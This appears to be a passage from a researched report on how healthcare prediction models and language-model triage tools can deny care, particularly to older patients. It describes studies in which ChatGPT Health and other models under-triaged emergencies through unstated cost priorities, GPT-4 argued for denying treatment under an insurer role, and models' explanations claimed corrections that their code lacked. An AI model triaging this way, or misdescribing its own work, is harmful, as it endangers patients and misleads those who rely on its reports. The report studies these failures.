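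Researchers still train models to predict cost. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used tools, including this one, by how well they did so. *Healthcare cost prediction for heterogeneous patient profiles using deep learning models* (2025) aims to reduce disparities in care by making cost forecasts more accurate and more equitable for high-need patients. Better forecasts will help an insurer set its budget, but they do not correct the bias when a health system uses them to decide who gets care. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) argues that spending forecasts can properly inform prices and reserves, but that predicted spending alone may be the wrong criterion for finding the people who would benefit from more care.

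Training the model to predict diagnoses instead of cost has limits too. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that medical records miss illness in people who receive poor care or have trouble reaching a doctor. Someone who rarely sees a doctor will have few recorded conditions, so a model trained to predict them will underestimate how sick she is, much as the cost model did. The measure of health in the 2019 study has the same flaw. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients than in White patients, the true gap in health was larger than the researchers measured. Laboratory results are harder to distort, but they exist only for patients who have been tested.

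Even an accurate measure of illness may not identify the patients who would gain the most from the programme, because they may not be the ones with the greatest needs. A patient with eight chronic conditions may have problems that extra appointments cannot solve, while someone with two might stay out of hospital because a nurse noticed that she had stopped taking her tablets. To find the patients who would benefit, a developer has to estimate the programme's causal effect on each of them, which a forecast of illness does not provide.

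### What a cost label does to older patients

Older people's care usually costs more than younger people's, so a model that treats cost as need will tend to rank them higher. Suppose a model correctly predicts that care will cost $30,000 next year for an 80-year-old woman and $6,000 for a 45-year-old. A care-management programme that ranks patients by expected cost puts the 80-year-old first, but a score that subtracts cost counts the same $30,000 against her. The forecast can help or harm her depending on how the organisation uses it, and an audit of its accuracy would give the same result in both cases.

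Average spending by age doesn't show whether the label is fair to older patients, however. The 2019 study compared the costs of Black and White patients who were equally ill, and a test for age bias would have to compare equally ill 60-year-olds and 85-year-olds in the same way. If doctors refer the 85-year-old to fewer surgeons and specialists, her spending will understate her need, and the model will rank her too low among the sick even though it ranks her above most 45-year-olds. If doctors instead admit her to hospital more readily, her spending will overstate her need.

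Obermeyer and colleagues reported their main results by race, not by age. The manufacturer's replication covered commercially insured patients, whereas most Americans over 65 have Medicare. Neither analysis can show whether the cost label overstates or understates older patients' health needs. An auditor could test this with the same method by grouping patients by age and comparing their health at equal scores.

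Death also distorts the label. A patient who dies in February runs up only two months of bills that year, so a model trained on calendar-year spending will predict low spending for some very sick people. In *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Autor (2025) describes a 2016 study of Medicare spending by Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues. For people who died in 2008, the researchers found lower spending when they counted from 1 January than when they counted the twelve months before death.

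For most older patients this distortion is probably small, because death is hard to predict. Only about one Medicare patient in twenty had a predicted risk above 25% of dying within the year. The 1% of patients at highest risk, whose predicted risk was above 46%, accounted for less than 5% of total spending, and 45% of them survived the year. This weakens a common argument for refusing expensive care to people who are expected to die, because a payer that cut off everyone in that group would save little money and deny care to many people who lived, at least with the care they were then getting.

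### Patients who look safe because doctors treated them

Whether a patient died can be a misleading label, because the records show what happened after doctors had treated the patient. It still seems a much better label than cost, since it is usually recorded correctly and everyone agrees that it matters.

The standard example comes from a decision close to emergency triage, whether to admit a patient with pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large US project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced rules that a person could read, including a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent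 asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that had kept them alive.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but nobody could interpret them. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome above one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.) The project used logistic regression anyway, because its researchers knew how to correct the networks for asthma but could not find out what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared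 to be at low risk.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, and trained a model whose workings a doctor can inspect. It adds up a separate risk curve for each fact about the patient, plus a few curves for pairs of facts. It was slightly more accurate than the other methods they tried on that dataset, and it learned the asthma pattern again. It also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern the earlier project had not noticed. The researchers suspect that these patients also got more care, and got it sooner.

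On the curve for age, the risk of death climbs steeply from the late sixties, jumps at about 86 and then levels off. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, perhaps without realising it, and that this raises their death rate. They add that the jump may be an artefact, because the estimates are less certain at those ages. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) was more confident about jumps at round-number ages in general, attributing them almost always to human behaviour or policy. If differences in treatment caused the jump at 86, the label misleads in the opposite direction from asthma, because patients who received less care look more dangerously ill than their disease alone would make them.

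The simplest way to repair the model is to edit it. A doctor can delete the asthma curve, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Caruana advises developers to leave suspect inputs in during training and edit the model afterwards. That makes sense, because a model without an asthma field could pick up the same pattern from wheezing, where nobody would think to look.

But someone has to notice the error first. Asthma stood out because any doctor knows that it makes pneumonia more dangerous. A doctor who saw the risk jump at age 86 would probably not find it strange. Deletion also makes the model treat asthma as irrelevant, even though asthmatics who stay at home are at much higher risk. The right size for the correction has to come from outside the data. The 2015 team also considered relabeling every asthmatic in the data as having died, but rejected this because it confuses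 receiving care with dying.

A more general repair changes what the model learns from. Write *X* for the recorded facts about a patient, *T* = 1 if she received the treatment and *T* = 0 if she did not, and *Y* for what happened to her. An ordinary model estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the average outcome of patients like her under whatever care they got. The doctor deciding whether to send her home needs E[*Y*(0) | *X*], where *Y*(0) is what would happen to her without the treatment. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, give the conditions under which

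E[*Y*(0) | *X*] = E[*Y* | *X*, *T* = 0].

The developer can train the model on untreated patients only. This works if the records capture everything that influenced both the doctors' decision and the outcome, and if some patients of every kind went untreated. Both conditions look doubtful in the pneumonia case. Any asthmatics whom doctors sent home were probably milder cases in ways the records don't show, so the model would still underestimate the risk to asthmatics. If doctors sent no asthmatics home, the model would have no untreated asthmatics to learn from.

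An insurer that wants to forecast deaths under current care can use the original pneumonia model without repairing it. Caruana describes the model as correct for actuarial use but unsafe for treatment decisions, even though its accuracy is the same in both cases.

Developers increasingly ask language models to write their prediction code, so the language model may choose the target. Zhang and Coston tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks of this kind, including a healthcare task in which the right target was a patient's outcome without the intervention. With no hint in the prompt, none of the six older models' healthcare programs corrected for the effect of past decisions on outcomes, and only 2% of those from five newer models did. In 40% of the newer models' healthcare answers, the explanation mentioned this effect but the code didn't correct for it. When the prompt specified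 the target, the assumption behind it and the procedure, 99–100% of programs were correct.

The instruction is easy to give for someone who already knows it is needed, but others may accept the outcome measure the AI suggests. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that researchers had randomly assigned their AI agent to favour.

### Deaths that follow from withheld care

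If a hospital acted on the asthma error, the error would come to light, because asthmatics sent home would begin to die, contrary to the predictions. But when a model leads doctors to withhold care from people it predicted would die, their deaths make the predictions look correct. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues worked out when this happens.

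Their hypothetical example concerns radiotherapy for people with terminal cancer. A hospital wants to spare patients the side effects if they have little time left, so it uses a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now refusing the patients who would have gained most and treating those who gain little. The refused patients die even sooner than before, and the model separates survivors from non-survivors at least as well as it used to.

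The same thing can happen with age. In an invented example, a hospital sees 100 younger and 100 older patients with the same illness each year. Treatment raises survival from 60% to 80% in the younger group and from 30% to 60% in the older group, so the older patients benefit more. In the first year, the hospital treats everyone. A model trained on that year's records correctly predicts 80% survival for younger patients and 60% for older ones. In the second year, the hospital has only 100 places and reserves them for patients with a predicted survival above 70%.

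| Invented example | Year 1: everyone treated | Year 2: only patients above 70% treated |
|---|---|---|
| Younger patients who survive, of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Older patients who survive, of 100 | 60 | 30 |
| AUC of the model | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Thirty more older patients die in the second year, and the model's AUC goes up. The shortage means some patients have to go without a place, but the hospital chooses the wrong ones even if its only aim is to save lives. Giving all 100 places to the older group would have saved 120 people (60 in each group) instead of 110.

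A careful hospital would notice that the model had predicted 60% survival for the older patients but only 30% survived. The usual response is to retrain the model on recent data. The new version predicts 30%, which is correct for older patients who go untreated. Suppose that in the third year the hospital has room for everybody again and lowers its cut-off to 50%. It would have admitted the older patients under the original model, but under the retrained one it turns them away despite having empty beds, because the new prediction is based on deaths that its own refusals caused.

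van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose that a treatment helps every group and that a hospital gives it only to the group with the better outlook. Then the AUC will stay the same or rise after the hospital starts using the model. Whether that is bad news depends on what the hospital did before. If it used to treat everyone, a higher AUC means that the refused patients are doing worse. If it used to treat no one, a higher AUC means that the newly treated patients are doing better. A falling AUC can likewise be a sign of success, and a hospital that switched off its model for that reason might be ending a policy that saved lives.

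They also show that calibration, the match between predicted and observed rates, is no safer as a test. A model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has not changed patients' outcomes, because treatment decisions either stayed the same or changed only for patients whom the treatment does not affect. By their reading, US and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI still focus on predictive performance.

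The proof covers a deliberately simple case, with two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Real hospitals treat some patients and not others, and the researchers leave that case to later work. The proof also doesn't show how often such harm occurs. Doctors do already follow the practice it describes. In small cell lung cancer, they use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, which will sometimes be the right decision.

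The cycle can also start without a model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that if doctors have long given a group of patients worse care, an accurate model will predict worse outcomes for that group, and doctors who then withhold effective treatment will prolong the harm. The jump at 86 would be dangerous for this reason if doctors did treat those patients less. It would make a hospital that admits the patients at highest risk more likely to admit an 86-year-old, but in a shortage it would make a hospital that saves its ventilators for patients with good prospects more likely to refuse her one.

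The remedy is to predict two outcomes for each patient, one with the treatment and one without, and to base the decision on the difference. In the invented example, the difference would be 20 points for the younger group and 30 for the older. Estimating it takes either a large randomised trial with detailed patient records or ordinary records that contain everything that influenced the doctors' choices, and it is hard to be sure that ordinary records do. To find out whether a finished model helps patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives some doctors access to it and compares how all the patients fare. Comparing death rates before and after the model arrived is cheaper, but anything else that changed in the meantime will distort the result.

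These estimates are likely to be hardest to make for older patients. If a hospital has never given a treatment to anyone over 85, its records cannot show what the treatment would do for them, however much data it collects. Someone would first have to treat patients of that age, preferably in a trial.

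## Language models that triage with unstated priorities

When people ask a general-purpose language model, the kind of text-generating program behind ChatGPT, about their symptoms, critics have no formula or label to examine. dpa-AFX's *Independent Review Raises Safety Concerns Over ChatGPT Health Feature* reports that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT health questions. When the model tells one of them to wait, its advice implies a judgment about how bad it would be to miss an emergency. Nobody has stated that judgment, so researchers have had to infer it from the answers.

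### From a probability to a referral

Every triage recommendation combines a probability with a judgement about which error is worse. For the man with chest pain, that judgement was *k*, how many times worse it is to miss a heart attack than to refer him needlessly.

To show both costs, write *M* for the cost of a missed emergency (a false negative) and *U* for the cost of an unnecessary referral (a false positive). Then *k* is *M* / *U*, and the earlier rule, to refer when the probability *p* is above 1/(1 + *k*), becomes

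*p* > *U* / (*U* + *M*).

If *M* is ten times *U*, the threshold is 1/11, so anyone with more than about a 9% chance of an emergency should go. If *U* is ten times *M*, the threshold is 10/11, so a patient should stay at home unless the chance of an emergency is above about 91%.

Suppose 100 patients each have a 20% chance of needing emergency care. Sending them all to the emergency room would cause about 80 unnecessary visits, and sending none would miss about 20 emergencies.

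| Cost ratio (invented example) | Threshold | Cost of referring all 100 | Cost of referring none | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 9% | 80 | 200 | Refer |
| 1:1 | 50% | 80 | 20 | Keep at home |
| 1:10 | 91% | 800 | 20 | Keep at home |

Few people would openly defend a ratio of 1:10 for a life-threatening illness. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out that hospital protocols for stroke, sepsis and heart attacks deliberately accept false alarms. The researchers also argue that no single ratio is right everywhere, since different ratios may be reasonable for a crowded city hospital and an anxious parent at midnight. The formula covers one patient at a time, so in a full emergency department *U* has to include the harm to everyone who waits longer.

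### The emergencies ChatGPT Health missed

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on matters such as how soon to see a doctor. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it on emergency triage. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each, making 60 vignettes. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results. Three doctors set the correct advice for each vignette on a four-level scale: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. For half the vignettes, they accepted two neighbouring levels as correct.

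The researchers then varied four facts that should not affect urgency, testing every combination (a factorial design). The patient was Black or white, and a man or a woman. Some versions mentioned an obstacle to care, such as a lack of transport, and some included a misleading remark, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. That made 16 versions of each vignette and 960 responses.

Among the vignettes with one correct answer, ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the urgency scale. It was right for 93.0% of patients who should see a doctor within weeks. It under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 emergency responses (51.6%), each time advising a doctor's appointment within 24–48 hours. It also over-triaged 64.8% of patients who could have stayed at home. It told most of these patients to schedule a doctor's visit and sent none to an emergency department, although dpa-AFX says they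 were told to seek urgent care.

The 51.6% figure is based on 64 responses to only four vignettes about two patients, a 36-year-old with worsening asthma and a 23-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health identified slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing but then discounted it. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, none of its 128 responses under-triaged the patient. The study therefore doesn't support the claim that the tool misses half of all emergencies.

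The borderline cases are better evidence of a general leaning because there were more of them. Where the doctors accepted either an appointment within 24–48 hours or the emergency department, ChatGPT Health chose the appointment 72.7% of the time. Each choice was defensible, but together they suggest a fairly high threshold for emergency referral.

Misleading remarks raised the share of responses in which the advice shifted in borderline cases, from 3.3% to 13.3%. About half of all shifts were towards less urgent care. Race, sex and obstacles to care had no statistically significant effect, but the results were too imprecise to rule one out. They are compatible with under-triage anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher for Black patients than for white patients.

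The researchers also found that a crisis-line banner appeared inconsistently. In one vignette, a 27-year-old mentioned thoughts of taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results, even though those results do not make the patient any safer.

OpenAI welcomed independent research but said that it continually updates the model and that the study did not reflect typical use, according to NDTV's *ChatGPT Health Under-Assesses Emergencies, Big Study Warns Of Safety Risks*. Ramaswamy and colleagues had already argued that results in ordinary use are unlikely to be better, because real users leave out symptoms and misapply advice. That is plausible, but real users can also answer follow-up questions, which the test did not allow. OpenAI has since announced Health in ChatGPT,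 a space for sharing medical records, as CBS News's *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* describes. The study can't show how that newer service triages.

### Recovering the cost ratio from a model's answers

A tool that sends an emergency patient to a routine appointment may have failed to recognise the danger, or it may have set its threshold for emergency care too high. Better medical knowledge would help only with the first problem. Yamin and colleagues, at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, reused the ChatGPT Health vignettes to separate the two. Their main analysis excluded 384 variants in which doctors were unsure whether the patient needed the emergency department, leaving 576 cases, of which 64 were emergencies.

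The researchers put each case to a language model in two separate queries. One asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, with no mention of costs or decisions. The other asked only whether the patient should go to the emergency department now, yes or no. Comparing the answers shows the probability above which the model refers patients. If it refers almost everyone above 15% and almost no one below, it behaves as if a missed emergency were about 5.7 times as bad as an unnecessary referral (0.85 / 0.15). Actual answers don't divide this cleanly, so the researchers fitted a statistical model to find the threshold that best explained each set of decisions. The resulting rule generally matched 80% to 100% of a language model's choices.

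Yamin and colleagues compared ChatGPT Health's published answers with those of GPT-5-mini, the OpenAI model it reportedly ran on, and of other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. ChatGPT Health caught about 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. With no priority stated, the other model families in the main comparison caught 94–100% of emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12–28%. Yet all the models in that comparison, including GPT-5-mini, ranked patients by risk well, with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99. They infer that the models differed mostly in their implicit preferences, and that an unstated preference against referral explains much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage.

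To test whether a stated priority would change the decisions, the researchers added a ratio to the prompt, from 1:100 to 100:1, stating how bad a missed emergency was relative to an unnecessary referral. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Across all the models, the prompts could move decisions along most of the range from making few referrals to catching nearly every emergency.

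GPT-5.4 followed the instruction closely even with minimal reasoning, meaning little intermediate work before it answered. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to it with reasoning switched off or at its minimum. Anthropic's Claude models moved in the requested direction, but not as far as asked. A hospital that writes "10:1" into a prompt would still have to check what ratio the model actually applies.

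Yamin and colleagues give two caveats. First, at the same false-alarm rate, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probability estimates should have allowed, and no choice of cost ratio can close that gap. They suggest that the tool may not have followed a single consistent trade-off. The prompting result fits that suggestion, because lowering a threshold normally brings more false alarms, but GPT-5-mini caught more emergencies without an increase in false alarms. Second, they could not reproduce the product, because the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer publicly available and OpenAI has not disclosed its system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model) or safeguards.

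The default ratios also complicate the explanation. The models' unprompted decisions favoured safety moderately to strongly relative to their own probability estimates, which is unexpected in a model reluctant to refer. The product's hidden instructions might account for the difference. A model whose probability estimates are too low could also miss emergencies while apparently applying a cautious threshold, and Yamin and colleagues found most of the models poorly calibrated.

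The high AUCs also need some caution, because the 64 emergencies are 16 versions each of the same four vignettes. An AUC of 0.99 therefore mostly shows that a model ranked two young patients above the people in 32 other vignettes. A second analysis covered 1,248 variants, including textbook emergencies, and counted the doctors' uncertain cases as emergencies. The AUCs were still 0.88 to 0.94, which is stronger evidence that the models can recognise urgent illness.

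Some models seem to be worse than others at judging urgency. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4.7% of its responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. If the models differed only in how they weighed under-triage against over-triage, Grok should have over-triaged least. Instead, it over-triaged in 7.3% of its responses, compared with 5.3% for ChatGPT-5.5, though a difference that small could be chance.

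If a model ranks patients well but uses the wrong threshold, a hospital can set the threshold itself. Yamin and colleagues propose that the hospital's doctors review a modest sample of local cases and choose a cost ratio. Software would then find the probability threshold that gives the lowest total cost on those cases. This works even if the model's probabilities are consistently too high or too low, as long as it ranks patients well and the pattern stays stable. The hospital could instead require the model to catch a minimum share of emergencies, a kind of rule that a later section examines.

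### When the answer format changes the advice

Ramaswamy and colleagues required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters and did not allow it to ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue that these conditions produced much of the reported failure. They ran the basic version of all 60 vignettes through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, changing the wording of the case or the form of the answer but keeping the medical facts the same. Two of the six, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also acted as judges, converting free-text answers to the four-level scale.

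| Wording of the case and form of the answer | Acceptable advice, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but under-triage of the emergency vignettes tripled between the first row and the third. Every answer scored as a miss in the third row was only one level less urgent than the correct answer. The typical advice to the diabetic patient was to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unobtainable. The scoring models were told to judge the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so they often recorded this advice as an appointment within 24–48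 hours.

The threshold formula allows only two choices, referring the patient or keeping them at home, so it leaves out this kind of answer. A good clinician can often find out more before deciding. If a patient has a 20% chance of an emergency, a home glucose reading might change that to 2% or 90% within minutes. About 60% of the free-text answers made escalation depend on information the model did not have. The safety of such advice depends on whether the patient follows it, which a single-message test cannot measure.

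In earlier experiments on their own asthma case, the same researchers had found the opposite effect. When the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department in 4 of 25 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none, but both recommended it every time in free text. The researchers concluded in an earlier version of the paper that natural conversation fixes triage errors, but they now say this does not hold in general.

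They also question the original study's standard for the asthma patient. The doctor who audited the answers disagreed that the emergency department was the only defensible choice for someone who could still speak in full sentences. If that is right, many of the 28 asthma errors are disagreements between doctors. But one auditor cannot settle the matter, and Ramaswamy and colleagues maintain that no experienced clinician would delay care in these cases.

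Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health. They note that in the original data it under-triaged only one of the basic versions of the four emergency vignettes, so part of the 51.6% comes from versions they did not run. Each format also produced a new answer, so they cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

In a related experiment, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) examined three smaller models whose internal activity is open to inspection. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, they describe training a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell emergencies from other cases using only that activity. While the models were processing the case, the probe reached an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00, whether or not the prompt later required a letter. For one of the models, Qwen3-8B, the AUC fell to about 0.5, no better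 than chance, just before the model answered.

That result places the problem near the point where the model chooses an answer, but a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. When the researchers altered internal features linked to the answer format in the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, at most two of its 60 answers changed. ChatGPT Health does not use any of the three models.

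On both accounts, a model can recognise an urgent case and still give the wrong advice. They differ on whether the cause is an implicit preference or the required answer format. The two are hard to separate, since the format can change which error a model makes. On patient-style messages, Gemma 3 4B made 20 under-triage errors and 7 over-triage errors when it had to pick a letter, but 5 under-triage and 8 over-triage errors in free text. A researcher would conclude that the model was reluctant to refer if they recovered its cost ratio from the letters, but not if they used the free text. A recovered ratio therefore depends on both the model and how the question is asked. Yamin and colleagues, for instance, asked a yes-or-no question where the original study offered four levels.

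### Advice that depends on the role

A user can also change a model's priorities by giving it a role, without mentioning costs. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (2024), Yu, Healey and colleagues describe giving GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, a request for growth hormone for a child. The model recommended the treatment when asked to act as an endocrinologist, a specialist in hormones, but argued for denying it when asked to act as an insurer's representative, even though the patient and the medical facts were the same. This example comes from coverage review, not emergency triage, and a single illustration can't show how often a role reverses the advice.

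It also doesn't show that the model's estimate of the benefit changed. GPT-4 may simply have produced the text that the role called for, just as a person told to represent an insurer will make the insurer's case whatever she privately thinks of the treatment. Asking separately, under each role, how likely the child is to benefit would help distinguish a changed estimate from a changed priority.

The difference matters little to a family that receives the denial. The letter would cite medical criteria, and the instruction that produced it would normally stay inside the insurer's software. An appeal reviewer who saw only the letter could check whether the criteria applied, but could not tell that the same model, given another role, could also argue for approval. A record of the full prompt would at least let the reviewer compare the model's answers under different roles.

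Whoever sets the penalties for triage errors can also determine which model looks best. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) tested three models on 200 synthetic fever cases, based on patterns in the records of Nigerian primary health centres. The models had to choose between treating the patient on site, referring her that day and referring her immediately. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, recommended same-day referral for 77 of the 100 patients who needed immediate referral. When the researchers set a high penalty for unnecessary referrals, to represent hospitals near capacity, that model had the lowest average penalty, 1.31 per case. A crude rule that referred everyone the same day did almost as well, at 1.33. When the researchers instead set a very high penalty for missed emergencies, referring everyone immediately had the lowest average penalty, ahead of all three models.

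Both researchers work for the company that runs the triage platform the records came from. Their results for a third, balanced set of costs also look unreliable. They report that Llama 3.3 70B narrowly beat Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 1.86 against 1.91, but the costs and error counts in the paper imply no more than 0.90 for Claude and at least 0.91 for Llama, which would put Claude ahead. The warning about Llama 3.1 8B rests on a count of downgraded emergencies, not on those totals.

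### What these studies leave open about age

Ramaswamy and colleagues varied race and sex but not age. The two emergency patients behind the 51.6% figure were 23 and 36 years old, so the figure does not show how ChatGPT Health would have triaged an 80-year-old with the same symptoms. The reanalysis and the replication used the same vignettes and have the same limitation. The cost ratios that Yamin and colleagues recovered do not show the effect of age either, because each is a single figure for patients of all ages. If a model weighed a missed emergency at 10:1 for younger patients and 2:1 for older ones, the overall ratio could fall between the two and look unremarkable.

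A test that changes only the patient's age and counts referrals could mislead, because the same stomach pain may be more dangerous at 85 than at 45. A model that applies the same standard to both patients might refer only the older one. Asking for the probability and the decision separately, as Yamin and colleagues did, would make the comparison fairer. In the invented example below, three models all estimate the probability of an emergency at 15% for the younger patient and 30% for the older one.

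| Invented example | Aged 45 (15%) | Aged 85 (30%) | Can one threshold explain both decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Stay at home | Refer | Yes, for example 20% |
| Model B | Refer | Refer | Yes, for example 10% |
| Model C | Refer | Stay at home | No |

Model A applies the same standard to both patients, even though it treats them differently. Model C must be using a threshold of 15% or less for the younger patient and at least 30% for the older one. These thresholds weight a missed emergency at least 5.7 times as heavily as an unnecessary visit at age 45, and at most 2.3 times as heavily at 85. Model B appears to treat the patients equally, but its thresholds could be 10% and 25%, and only cases with lower probabilities would reveal the difference.

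This test would miss a bias in the model's probability estimates. If a model had learned from records or writing in which doctors overlooked serious illness in older people, it might put the older patient's risk at 10% when it was really 30%. It could then apply the same threshold to everyone and still keep her at home. To find that error, researchers would have to compare the model's probabilities with what happened to real patients in each age group, because invented vignettes have no real outcomes.

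A higher threshold for older patients would not always be a mistake. A night on a hospital trolley can cause confusion or an infection in a frail 85-year-old, so an unnecessary referral may harm her more than it would harm a 45-year-old. But that argument rests on frailty and the patient's own interests, so it would not justify a higher threshold for a fit 85-year-old or one chosen to save money. When a language model's threshold comes from its default settings, nobody has had to say whether the reason is frailty, age alone or saving money.

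## Data and software errors that lead to wrong denials

Even if a hospital chooses and publishes a defensible objective, it can deny a patient who should be treated under that objective because someone typed a wrong number. With correct figures, the 45-year-old's invented life-year score is +$110,000, and she gets her $40,000 treatment. An extra zero in the price, or a misplaced decimal point in the survival gain, would lead to a denial.

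| Invented example, age 45 | Calculation | Score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct entries | $25,000 × 0.20 × 30 − $40,000 | +$110,000 | Treat |
| Price entered as $400,000 | $25,000 × 0.20 × 30 − $400,000 | −$250,000 | Deny |
| Survival gain entered as 0.02 | $25,000 × 0.02 × 30 − $40,000 | −$25,000 | Deny |

Much smaller errors can change the result for an older patient. Suppose a 75-year-old with the same illness can expect 10 more years, so her correct score is +$10,000. If someone enters the price as $52,000, her score falls to −$2,000 and the software denies her the treatment. The 45-year-old would still score +$98,000. Errors can also favour a patient. If someone enters the price as $4,000, the 85-year-old scores +$21,000 and gets a treatment that the policy refuses her.

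### How errors get in

Some errors are in the data recorded about the patient. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018), an investigation for The Verge, describes an assessor who recorded no foot problems for a person because they were an amputee. Older patients have longer records, which leave more room for such mistakes. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a record with 10 entries has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with 60 entries has about a 45% chance, though most of those errors would not change a decision.

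Missing entries can also cause a model to make errors. If software treats a blank as "no such condition", an 85-year-old whose heart failure is recorded only at another hospital will look healthier than she is, and a tool that gives care to the neediest will rank her too low.

A coding mistake recurs for every patient it applies to. According to the legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron, cited by Lecher, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system in the mid-2000s, and the system denied Medicaid to pregnant women. A mistake about one diagnosis affects only people who have that diagnosis, so someone with eight conditions is more exposed to such mistakes than someone with one.

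Models also go out of date. In 2011 Idaho adopted a tool that set personal budgets for disabled people's care at home. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) reports that the state knew it had to recalibrate the tool every year to match current costs, but did not. When carers' wages rise, a fixed budget buys fewer hours, and the people who need the most hours lose the most. Similarly, if an operation has become safer for people in their eighties since developers collected the data for a survival model, the model will understate how much those patients would gain from it.

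A model may also be unreliable for patients unlike those in its training data. The judge in the Idaho case found that the state had built its tool on a small, unrepresentative data set. According to Lecher, the state had discarded most of its original data as flawed and used the rest, and some people's funds fell by as much as 42%. Older patients face this problem whenever a developer has few records of people their age. Correcting a patient's own record does not fix this, because the fault is in what the model learned from other people's records.

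Old prices or unsuitable training data count as technical errors if they conflict with the tool's specification. A tool that is supposed to cover the current cost of care has an error if it uses prices from five years ago. If the specification calls for those old prices, the tool is working correctly and the complaint is about the policy.

### The Arkansas home-care case

Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, pays for help at home for many elderly and disabled people. *Calculated Need*, by Osman, Paul and Weil, explains that each state designs its own eligibility rules. The Arkansas dispute was about how many hours of help the state would pay for, so it is closer to coverage review than to emergency triage.

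For years, nurses in Arkansas assessed people and used their own judgement to decide how many hours of care each person received, up to 56 a week. In January 2016 the state merged its programmes for adults with physical disabilities and for frail elderly people into one called ARChoices. The Arkansas Department of Human Services, which runs ARChoices, says the federal government approved the change on the understanding that the state would start using an objective tool to allocate hours.

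Under the new method, an assessor still asked a long list of questions, but only about 60 affected a person's hours of care. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a handout for people facing cuts, lists some of them, including diagnoses such as multiple sclerosis and diabetes, treatments such as dialysis, and the help a person needed to eat or turn over in bed. The software scored the answers and followed a kind of flowchart to place each person in a group, and the state assigned each group a number of hours. For some people, scoring three instead of four on one of a handful of items meant losing dozens of hours a month. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports that the formula limited most of the programme's 8,800 recipients to fewer than 40 hours a week.

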